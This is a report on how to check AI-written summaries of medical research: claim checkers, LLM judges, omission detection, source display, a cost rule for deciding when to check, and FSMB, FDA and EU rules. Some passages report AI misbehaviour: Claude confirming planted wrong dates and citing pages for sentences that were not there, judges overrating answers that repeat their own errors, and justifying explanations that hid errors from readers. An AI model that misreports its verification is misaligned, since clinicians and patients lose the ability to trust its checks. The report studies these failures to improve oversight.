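The checker splits the summary into single claims, because a sentence can be partly right. For each claim, it finds the best-matching source passage, compares the two, and labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. It then flags the doubtful claims for the reader, or has an LLM rewrite or delete them. The table shows how this might work for the answer about the 74-year-old man with a past stomach ulcer.

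| Claim | Best-matching passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The drug cut second heart attacks by 25% over three years | The trial's abstract: relative risk 0.75 | Supported |
| Serious bleeding occurred in 2% of those who took the drug | The trial's abstract: 100 people (2.0%) | Supported |
| The drug lowers the risk of stroke | None (the cited paper measured how fast volunteers cleared the drug) | Unsupported |
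| The drug is a good option for this patient | None | Unsupported |

The checker would flag the stroke claim within seconds, but it would not detect that the answer left out the bleeding rate with placebo, because no claim in the answer mentions that rate.

Splitting a summary into separate claims is hard because a claim can lose its meaning outside its paragraph. "It doubled the rate" can't be checked without knowing the drug, the outcome and the comparison. For SciConBench, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.1 split each sentence and replace words such as "it" with what they referred to. A smaller model then restored missing comparisons and conditions and removed duplicates. Doctors judged 96.4% of 469 resulting facts faithful to the original sentence. At that rate, an answer with 34 facts would have about one that misstates the original, and the software would check a claim that the answer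 didn't make.

### Entailment models

An entailment model is a fairly small language model trained to estimate how likely it is that a source text implies a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. These models need little computing power, but Williams found that one of them missed the most common kind of error.

Williams used the model to score 1,800 trial summaries and compared its scores with one person's ratings of 51 of them. Summaries with higher entailment scores tended to be more faithful overall, but the correlation was weak (0.30, where 1 would be perfect). For unsupported claims, the worst problem in that study, the correlation was effectively zero (−0.06).

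Williams suggests that a plausible addition, such as an explanation of how the drug works, can get a normal score because it doesn't conflict with the trial record. The model also gave most sentences low scores. The average probability of entailment was between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on which LLM wrote the summary, so invented sentences may have had little room to score lower than accurate ones. A larger entailment model might do better.

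### A second LLM as judge

The other common checker is a second LLM, which receives the claim, the source and a definition of each label. It can quote the sentence it based its decision on and give a reason, so that a person can check both.

Jung and colleagues tested three small LLMs as judges for SciConBench and chose GPT-5.4-mini. Its macro F1 against the doctors' final labels was 0.837 for correctness (whether the review supports a fact in the answer) and 0.868 for coverage (whether the answer includes a fact from the review). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label such as "contradicted" counts as much as a common one.

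| Average agreement | Correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two doctors | 69.1% | 83.2% |
| Between the judge and each doctor | 69.5% | 85.4% |

The judge therefore agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same facts to choose the best model and settings.

The judge is accurate enough to compare tools across hundreds of answers, but not to certify a single answer. Its correctness labels matched the doctors' final labels 83% of the time, so about six labels would be wrong in an answer with 34 facts. The test also had at most 19 contradicted facts, too few to show how often the judge misses a contradiction. If the judge had missed 3 of the 19, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 40%.

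The judge had only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, while the doctors could read the whole review. A "supported" label therefore means only that a claim agrees with the abstract and summary, not that it is true.

The judge typically erred by reading too literally. For example, one claim said that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with colds or sinus infections. The review had found no benefit for colds or for a closely related nasal infection. Both doctors accepted the claim, but the judge rejected it because the claim and the review used different names for the conditions and outcomes. A tool that deleted every claim such a judge rejected would remove some true ones, perhaps including a warning about side effects. Flagging rejected claims is safer because the reader can still see them.

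Another LLM judge might do much worse. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) compared two LLM judges with two biotechnology students on 100 outputs, many chosen for being difficult. One judge's verdicts agreed very little with either student's. A company that advertises "AI-verified" answers should therefore report how closely its own judge's verdicts matched those of experts.

### When the checker has to find the evidence

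SciConBench's judge is given the right review, but a checker for a chatbot's answer may have to search for evidence, which is much harder. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking on chatbot answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the errors. For each claim, a search program fetched ten passages from a collection of 30 million, and GPT-5.4 judged the claim against them.

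Even with the best search method, GPT-5.4 marked only 25.6% of the errors as refuted. Also flagging claims with missing or conflicting evidence raised the share of errors caught to 55.8%, but more than half of the flags were then false alarms. The same system caught 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from particular research papers.

When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 use eight times as much reasoning, it caught the same share of errors. Searching Google instead of the fixed collection lowered the share to 17.4%. Much of the difficulty came from passages that were on the right topic but didn't settle the claim. For example, a claim might give an adult ibuprofen dose of 400 mg, while the passage gives 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The checker would have to work out that 400 mg is 6.7 mg per kilogram for someone who weighs 60 kg.

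A literature summary usually cites its sources, so a checker can compare the summary with those papers without searching for evidence. It still has to search to determine whether the conclusion fits all the evidence.

### Missing facts and planted errors

LLM judges are much worse at noticing what a text leaves out than at spotting what is wrong in it. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single fact removed, added or changed. They tested how often eight versions of an LLM judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. The judges scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or changed, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was removed.

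The LLM was better at finding omissions in consultation notes when it first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. Asking "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed most of the incomplete notes. The method might work better on trial summaries, which need only about eight standard items, such as the population, comparison and harms, whereas consultation notes can contain dozens of relevant facts.

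LLMs can also miss obvious errors. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to check data that a person had extracted from ten documents. The researchers had planted 39 errors in the data, including wrong publication dates, swapped rows and columns, and random sentences. Claude found two of them. It confirmed nine of the ten wrong dates, and it cited specific pages as the source of two of the random sentences, though the sentences were not there. A reader would naturally take a page number as a sign that the LLM had checked the page.

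The documents were about urban planning policy rather than clinical trials, and the researchers gave Claude five at once with a single request. SciConBench's judge gets one claim and one short text at a time, which probably explains part of the difference. The model's age may explain some of it too. But a later test also had poor results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two LLMs, neither a leading model, found only 12.1% of 145 errors in research manuscripts, and 22.2% when told to verify the content.

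Asking a chatbot "is this summary correct?" is a poor check. A better one is to give it the source and one claim at a time, then look up any passage it quotes.

### Showing the source beside the claim

Tools can also make it easier for people to check claims, for example by showing the relevant source passage next to each one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people without specialist training judge AI-extracted facts about three science news articles, with about 30% of the facts deliberately wrong. Some participants had the full article, some the three best-matching paragraphs, and some an LLM's explanation of the answer.

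People given the paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article and were about as accurate, though the full article may be better for complex answers. People given the LLM's explanation were also faster, but missed more errors. The LLM was told to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might mislead people less. Even so, a tool should show the source's own words rather than an LLM's explanation of why its answer is right.

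Highlighting has a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), which did not test medical summaries, highlighting the supporting facts helped people check answers about 15 seconds faster but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Many people also ignore sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform tested. Showing the source passage automatically would at least let readers see it without clicking.

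A stricter tool can show only text copied from the source. *SafeLLM* (2026) describes a system for clinical guidelines in which the LLM selects passages, for example by line number, instead of rewriting them. If a program then copies those lines, the LLM can't invent a dose. But it can still leave out a line that states an exception, and the researchers stress that completeness matters for patients' safety.

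### Extracting the facts before writing

A tool can also fill in a table of facts from each trial before an LLM writes anything. The table has a cell for each item, so a missing bleeding rate shows up as a gap. The system in *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds a value to the table only after a checking program has found it on the cited page. Every value had a page reference, but the system was 91.7% accurate on its own, so a page reference does not guarantee that a value is right. For example, a number can be on the page but belong to another group or time point.

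When people reviewed the 15.6% of cells that the system selected, accuracy rose to 95.2%. This removed about 42% of the errors with less than a sixth of the work of a full review. The remaining errors were presumably in cells that nobody reviewed. The result also covers only the table, and an LLM could still overgeneralise when turning an accurate table into prose.

For answers based on several papers, the table should list trials rather than papers, because one trial can produce many papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug, and two later papers, a reanalysis of that trial and a report of a separate one. When asked, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the separate trial all ten times. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted the reanalysis as independent support all five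 times.

The same thing happened with two other drugs. In two later examples, telling the model to group the papers by trial reduced the error rate from four in five to zero. The test was small, but the instruction is easy to add, and systematic reviewers already follow the same rule.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database of links between things such as drugs, diseases and papers. Williams used one to help choose ten relevant PubMed abstracts for each trial, then gave the abstracts to the LLMs along with the trial record. The average probability of entailment rose by 0.0125 from a starting value between 0.16 and 0.25, a relative gain of roughly 5% to 8%. The result was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but mainly because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries to compare.

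Readers probably wouldn't notice such a small change. The gain was also measured with the entailment model that could not detect unsupported claims, so it doesn't show whether the summaries had fewer of them. Williams didn't test the abstracts without the graph, so the abstracts alone may have produced the gain. The graph ended in December 2020, and a search of it for pembrolizumab, a widely used cancer drug, found no papers.

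### Expert review before release

A publisher could have an expert approve each summary before release. This makes more sense for a digest with thousands of subscribers than for a chatbot that writes a new answer to every question. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (JAMIA Open, 2026), Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues recommend human supervision of cancer research summaries. Their study tested whether a panel of five LLMs could find the claims that need a closer look, not whether expert review before release reduces errors.

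The LLM panel's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of an expert panel (kappa 0.67), and more closely than the experts agreed with one another (kappa 0.43). The higher kappa doesn't mean the LLMs are better judges than the experts, because combining several votes evens out individual mistakes. The 0.67 also comes from the voting threshold that gave the highest agreement, four votes out of five.

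The panel classed 9.6% of the facts in LLM-written scientific summaries as hallucinations, compared with 40.6% in plain-language summaries written by people. But the two sets covered different papers, and the panel checked each summary against only the paper's title and abstract. People had probably added background from outside the abstract to help lay readers. A publisher that rejected every unsupported statement would therefore lose useful explanations.

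Stenzl and colleagues propose marking the facts on which the LLMs disagree, so that readers can check them against the abstract. An expert reviewer could start with the same facts. Several of the researchers work for Pfizer, which sells cancer drugs. The LLMs date from 2024 or earlier.

### Whether software can replace a human check

The argument for relying on software is that people are not very good at checking summaries either. Junior clinicians missed most of GPT-4o's hallucinations, and few readers have time for a full check. A program that compares every claim with its cited source would probably catch more invented or mismatched claims than a hurried doctor would.

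But a second LLM may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same mistake.

Adding more LLM judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten LLM judges choose the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. Ten judges with that correlation give as much information as about 3.5 independent judges, using the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation.

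Stronger models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At those rates, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues show that agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated. The correlation may be lower when judges compare a claim with a source, because they depend less on what they learned in training.

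Better models may reduce these errors, but comparing a summary with its source can't reveal that the source is wrong. Even a perfect checker would label a summary that repeated the spin in the fulvestrant abstract as supported. To catch some of these problems, tools can also look up retractions or compare the published outcome with the trial's registered one, but neither check would catch fabricated data in a paper that hasn't been retracted.

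The source also contains nothing about the patient, so comparing the answer with the source would never reveal the 74-year-old's ulcer. A tool that could read his medical record might find the ulcer, but it would be checking a treatment decision, and none of the tests described here measured how well claim-checkers do that.

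## When a summary can serve as a reading aid and when it must be checked first

Neither people nor software reliably catch the errors in a summary, so readers have to decide when an unchecked one is good enough. Even the companies that sell these tools don't present them as a replacement for a doctor's judgement. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports that OpenEvidence's chief medical officer, Travis Zack, describes the service as a way to find literature that can inform decisions without dictating them. People disagree about how much a doctor can safely read without checking, and how thorough a check has to be before a treatment decision.

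### The case for reading without checking

Researchers publish far more than doctors can read. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, cite estimates of about 140 randomised trials and 80 systematic reviews a day. Reading the trial abstracts alone, at two minutes each, would take more than four and a half hours a day. No doctor needs all of them, but a general physician needs many because they treat most adult diseases. A doctor who skips the summary of a new trial will usually not read the trial either, so without an imperfect summary, they would often read nothing about it.

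Doctors already rely on short texts that they don't check. Many read only a paper's abstract, and expert digests contain errors too. Guthmann and colleagues found errors in more of the expert-written POEMs than of the Copilot summaries. If a family doctor may read a POEM without opening the paper, it is hard to see why the doctor shouldn't read a Copilot summary the same way.

One answer is that a POEM is a single published text, so when a reader reports a mistake, the publisher can correct it for everyone. A chatbot writes a new text for each user, so an error that one doctor notices may well recur in the next doctor's answer. This objection doesn't apply to an LLM-written digest whose subscribers all get the same text.

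### Trial Files, a digest written by an LLM

Zorcic and colleagues have run such a digest since June 2023. Their program searches Medline, a large index of medical papers, for new randomised trials in five leading journals, leaving out cancer trials. An OpenAI model then summarises only the abstracts, because most of the full articles were behind paywalls. Every two weeks, subscribers receive summaries of three trials, each either new or at least three years old and important to current practice. By March 2025 the team had sent 50 issues and had 648 subscribers.

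One person checked accuracy by comparing the summaries of 96 randomly chosen abstracts with the originals. An item counted as accurate only if the summary included it and got it right. The team tested the simple prompt "Summarize this abstract" and a detailed one with a list of what to include and an instruction to leave out anything not in the abstract.

| Item | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
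|---|---|---|
| Trial phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The detailed prompt helped a lot, and anyone can write one, but about one summary in seven still left out the sample size or got it wrong. Between 15% and 40% of summaries had at least one of the six items missing or wrong, depending on how often the errors occurred in the same summaries. Four of the 96 contained information that was not in the abstract.

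In a later check of 30 summaries from September and October 2025, the team found one wrong sample size, two wrong comparators and one wrong primary outcome. They found no errors in the other four items, which included the patient population and the treatment. But with only 30 summaries, an item could have a true error rate of up to about 10% and still show no errors.

Neither check covered the size of the effect or the harms, which a doctor most needs to know before prescribing. The results therefore support using the digest to learn that a trial exists and what it tested, but they provide little evidence about whether a doctor could rely on its account of the findings.

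A clinician compares every Trial Files summary with its abstract before it goes out, so subscribers can read the summaries without checking them. The team did not report how many errors the clinicians corrected.

The 43 subscribers who answered a survey rated the newsletter 4.7 out of 5 on average, and 42 of them agreed that the summaries included the key information they were looking for. But readers who haven't opened the original paper can't easily judge whether a summary includes its key information. Only about 7% of subscribers replied, and the first 40 were offered a coffee gift card. The newsletter study's own abstract incorrectly reports that all respondents agreed that the newsletter made it easier to keep up, when the results show that one was neutral. An LLM that summarised only the abstract would repeat the mistake.

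### Whether a specialised tool needs less checking

A study published in Nature Medicine in June 2026 casts doubt on whether a doctor can safely skip the check when a summary comes from a product built for medicine. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI with three general models. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a test of medical knowledge in the style of the US licensing exam, and 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores answers against clinicians' judgement. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

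| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The researchers also used 100 questions that NYU physicians had put to the hospital's chatbot. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, which performed about as well as the AI answers Google shows above its search results.

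OpenEvidence objected that the MedQA and HealthBench questions are public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, and UpToDate's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, added that a test written by an AI company can favour that company's models. GPT-5.2 got the top score on OpenAI's HealthBench, but Gemini and Claude also beat the clinical tools on it by more than 14 points. On MedQA, the gap between Claude and OpenEvidence was only three questions out of 500.

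Neither objection applies to the 100 NYU questions, which were not public. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not explained how they chose the questions and that NYU was developing its own clinical LLM. The second complaint has some merit, because TechTarget reports that the researchers recommend that hospitals build their own LLMs.

Three days after the study came out, OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison. In the resulting evaluation by Feng and colleagues, 149 physicians compared answers to real questions from OpenEvidence's users. They rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy and source quality. The company had supplied the questions, which may have suited its product and were much longer than the NYU ones. Feng suggests that the choice of questions and how the physicians scored the answers may explain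 the opposite results.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test that measures dangerous advice instead of overall quality, using real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In the July 2026 version, according to Palmer, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general LLMs. The most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation. This is better evidence for the clinical tools than Feng's, because the company did not choose the cases. But severe errors in one case out of 20 or 30 are still far too frequent for a doctor to follow the tools without checking.

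Doctors who reject every answer that is hard to confirm will also reject useful ones. In a randomised trial by the NOHARM researchers, physicians who used an LLM gave safer answers than those with conventional resources, but they would have done better still if they had ignored its good advice less often.

### The case for checking before a decision

Hake and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT could help family doctors get through the literature faster. Although they found few serious inaccuracies, they concluded that doctors should base life-critical decisions on a full and critical reading of the article, together with clinical guidelines. These recommendations are consistent because a mistake in choosing what to read usually wastes a few minutes, whereas a mistake in treatment can injure someone.

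When Bergsbaken and colleagues used OpenEvidence, one answer contained a dangerously high dose. A second resource helps in such cases because a reader would have found the error by checking the drug's label, but not by rereading the answer.

Nadler argues that doctors can judge for themselves how far to trust the tool. According to OpenEvidence, they start with questions they already know the answers to, and ask about other topics once they have seen how well it does. This is a sensible way to begin, but good answers on familiar topics may not justify trust on unfamiliar ones. A cardiologist's test questions are likely to concern common heart problems, on which there are many trials and guidelines. Good answers to those questions are weak evidence of how well the tool will answer one about a rare skin disease, where the cardiologist most needs help and is least able to spot a mistake.

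### A rule for deciding when to check

These arguments depend on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how much work it takes to find. A simple rule combines these three factors. Let *p* be the probability that the summary contains a serious error, *d* the chance that a check would catch it, *H* the harm if nobody catches it, and *C* the number of minutes a check takes. To make harm comparable with time, *H* is expressed as the number of minutes of work worth spending to prevent it.

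Using the summary unchecked has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Checking first costs *C*, plus the harm from errors that the check misses, which is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Hake and colleagues reported an error rate of 4 in 140, or about 2.9%. If a 10-minute check catches 80% of errors, doctors would catch one error for about every 440 minutes they spend checking (10 ÷ (0.0286 × 0.8)). A doctor should therefore check when an error would do more harm than about seven hours of work is worth. An avoidable hospital stay is well above that threshold.

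If the check catches only 15.8% of errors, the rate at which junior clinicians spotted GPT-4o's hallucinations, the break-even harm rises to about 2,200 minutes, or 37 hours.

These inputs are illustrative. Four errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1% to 7.1%, which puts the break-even harm between 180 and 1,100 minutes, even if we assume the 80% catch rate is right. The errors also came from an old model. The table shows the effect of using severe-error rates from NOHARM instead, but those rates are for treatment advice, which is riskier than a summary of one paper.

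| Chance of a serious error | Break-even harm if the check catches 80% | If it catches 15.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (Hake and colleagues) | 440 minutes | 2,200 minutes |
| 5.4% (highest rate for a clinical tool in NOHARM) | 230 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
| 24.6% (highest rate for a general LLM in NOHARM) | 50 minutes | 260 minutes |

The right-hand column shows that the worse people are at finding errors, the more harm it takes to justify a check. Oddly, the rule therefore seems to favour skipping checks when errors get through most easily. That is correct if the only choices are to check the summary or use it unchecked, because a check that finds almost nothing wastes time. But the doctor can also use another source.

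Suppose an error would do harm worth 10,000 minutes. With a 2.9% error rate, acting on the unchecked summary has an expected loss of 286 minutes. A good check reduces this to 67 minutes, including the 10 spent checking, and a poor one to 251. If the doctor can find the answer in a reliable guideline in 15 minutes, using the guideline is better than all three options. When the stakes are high, an unreliable check is therefore a reason to set the summary aside.

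The rule also treats every error as equally easy to catch, although a missing harm is much harder to notice than a wrong number. It leaves out false alarms, in which a doctor wrongly rejects a correct summary and the patient misses a useful treatment. Checking a summary against the paper can't reveal spin that rests on unreported results, or a better trial that the search missed, so the true chance of being misled is higher than *p*.

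Weighing the time a check takes against the harm it might prevent also raises a question of fairness, because the doctor spends the time while the patient bears the harm. A busy doctor may therefore set *H* too low without meaning to. Combining time and harm in one sum hides this problem by treating them as if they fell on the same person. Many patients would presumably want their doctor to spend the 10 minutes even if the sum came out slightly against checking.

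### Five uses

**Choosing papers to read.** If a summary makes a dull paper sound interesting, the doctor loses perhaps 20 minutes. That is far below the break-even point, so the summary isn't worth checking, provided the doctor opens the paper before acting on it. The bigger risk is that a summary leaves out a newly discovered harm, which could lead a doctor to skip the report of a trial of a drug they prescribe every week. For drugs like that, it is worth at least reading the abstract.

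At a journal club, where colleagues meet to discuss a paper, the paper is usually at hand, so checking a summary against it takes little extra time. If nobody has read the paper and the presenter works from an LLM's summary, ten people may go home with the same mistake. The break-even harm per person then falls from 440 minutes to 44. Members who read the paper first can still use a summary to practice finding what the LLM left out.

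**Changing a dose** requires a check every time. Looking up the drug's label takes about two minutes, and if that catches 80% of errors, the break-even harm is only about 90 minutes. An overdose of a heart medicine could do far more harm than that. Labels are less useful when doctors prescribe a drug for a condition the label doesn't cover, as US doctors do with misoprostol for miscarriage. They should then look for a guideline or ask a pharmacist.

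When a disease is rare, a summary is more likely to be wrong, and checking it takes longer and catches fewer errors. The relevant trials tend to be small, and Liu and colleagues found that chatbots are less likely to cite small trials. There may be no systematic review to compare the answer with, and the doctor may never have treated the disease before. If the error rate were 10%, the catch rate 30% and the check an hour long, the break-even harm would be 2,000 minutes, which a wrong treatment for a serious disease would easily exceed. After the check, 7% of answers would still contain an undetected error. Yet a summary may be most valuable for rare diseases, because the doctor has so little else to go on. It is probably best used to find the main papers and the specialists who wrote them, so that the doctor can call one before deciding on treatment.

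**A patient leaflet** needs the fullest check, because a clinic writes it once and many people read it. At the pace of the doctors who labelled facts for SciConBench, checking 34 facts would take 205 minutes. If 1,000 patients read the leaflet, the check is worthwhile if a serious error would do the average reader more harm than losing about nine minutes. The same reasoning supports the clinician's review at Trial Files. With 648 subscribers, a 10-minute check is worthwhile if an error would do each of them as much harm as losing about 40 seconds. A clinic should also ask a few patients to explain the leaflet in their own words, to see whether they understand it.

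### What US medical boards require

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the national body for the state boards that license and discipline US physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (April 2024) makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any resulting harm.

Under the FSMB policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why. Following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from a recommendation should document the reason. FSMB also expects physicians to tell patients when and how they use AI, and to be able to explain a treatment's risks and benefits without relying on it.

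"The service recommended it" would not be an acceptable reason for prescribing the heart-attack drug to the 74-year-old with a past stomach ulcer. The doctor would have to explain why preventing about one heart attack per 100 patients justified the extra bleeding in someone with his history. To explain that, the doctor would need most of the facts that a proper check would produce.

Parts of the policy are hard to comply with if taken literally. FSMB states that physicians can't ignore a tool's output and must document how they used it. Few doctors are likely to write a note about every quick question they put to OpenEvidence. FSMB probably had in mind tools that make a recommendation about a particular patient, not every search of the literature. Its policy is guidance for the state boards, which decide individual cases.

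### The FDA's test of independent review

FSMB's policy covers physicians, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the tools, but only those that count as medical devices. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in its current version of January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. It replaces guidance from 2022 that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

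- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include published studies.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Two of the FDA's examples show how the last condition works. In one, software analyses a database of clinical studies to rank approved cancer drugs for a patient. It identifies the full study reports, briefly describes the strength of each study and shows which ones best match the patient. The FDA would not treat it as a device. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but doesn't make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies, so the FDA would regulate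 it as a device.

This is close to the difference between summaries that a doctor can and can't check at level two. The examples don't settle whether a link makes the report available if it leads to a paywalled article that the doctor's hospital doesn't subscribe to.

The FDA discusses automation bias and considers that urgent decisions fail the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers also counts as a device, though under other policies the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of it. General chatbots mostly fall outside these rules because a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Palmer reports that the FDA does not regulate the clinical chatbots either.

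### Europe and the evidence organisations

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software intended to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale. A tool that only searches the literature and is not meant to guide an individual patient's care generally falls outside the regulation. The same service can therefore be a reference work or a medical device, depending on whether it is meant to report what a trial found or to advise what a particular patient should take.

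Some tools have gone through that assessment. Prof. Valmed, a decision-support system, has a class IIb certificate, one level above IIa. But in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, specialists who did not know which system had written each answer rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both Prof. Valmed and OpenEvidence. The researchers concluded that the results don't justify relying on any of these systems alone. A certificate shows that a maker has met legal requirements for safety and quality control, but it doesn't show that the tool's answers are better than a general chatbot's.

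The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices.

Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support systematic reviews published a joint position on AI in 2025. They allow reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't undermine the quality of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. The position applies to people who write reviews, not to doctors who read a chatbot's answer. But the organisations ask for evidence that a tool works on the task before anyone relies on it, which is more than FSMB asks of a doctor who consults one.

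### Whether these rules fit the evidence

All these rules rely to some extent on a professional noticing when the software is wrong. Ashoo argues that FSMB's expectation made sense in 2024, but that later studies make it doubtful whether physicians can meet it. He says that neither their review nor their training in AI is reliable protection, though he doesn't claim that they are incapable of checking AI output.

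FSMB's policy is easier to defend as a rule about responsibility than as a way to prevent errors. An injured patient needs someone to answer for the decision, and it was the doctor who chose the tool and could have opened a guideline. Doctors already answer for decisions based on a textbook or a colleague's advice. If only the software company were liable, doctors would have less reason to check its output.

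But holding doctors responsible may not make them much better at finding mistakes. The junior clinicians in the hallucination study caught no more errors when the clinical stakes were higher, so the threat of discipline might not help much. The threat might persuade some doctors to open the paper, which would probably help more than rereading the AI's answer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

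The FDA's condition has a different weakness. It concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, so a tool can meet it even if users rarely open the references. The FDA also assumes that doctors have time to review the studies when a decision isn't urgent, but a full check takes far longer than an ordinary appointment. Yet the FDA can't simply demand proof that doctors catch errors, because Congress defined the condition in law by what the software is intended to enable.

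The agency notes that developers may sometimes need to test whether their design meets the condition. In a demanding test, they would plant errors in the tool's answers, give clinicians only as much time as they have in practice, and measure the share of errors the clinicians catch. That share would be the *d* in the cost rule for that tool and those users. A hospital could then see whether showing the source passage beside each claim raises the share, for example from 20% to 60%, or hardly changes it.

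Doctors also lack information they would need to take responsibility for an AI tool's errors. FSMB recommends that hospitals give physicians performance reports on the tools the hospitals provide, but clinical AI companies often haven't offered researchers automated access for testing. Without it, outsiders have to type in questions by hand to measure how often a tool makes errors, as Oermann's team did. After the dispute over that team's study, OpenEvidence and Doximity gave the NOHARM researchers access, while UpToDate's Expert AI does not appear in their paper. Nadler says OpenEvidence will decide on future requests case by case.

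Error rates alone would not show whether patients do better or worse, and Spichak notes there is little independent evidence on this for either kind of tool. Oermann suggests tracking the patients of doctors with and without access to LLMs. Nadler proposes comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths across health systems that happen to have adopted different tools. Such comparisons would be faster than a long randomised trial, but hospitals that adopt a tool early may differ from the rest in staff, money and patients.

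FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will review the 2024 policy, study the research on safety and draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. The group will concentrate on AI that works with little or no supervision from a physician. It is unclear how much attention it will give to the more common case, in which a physician is nominally supervising but has only ten minutes to check a fluent summary.
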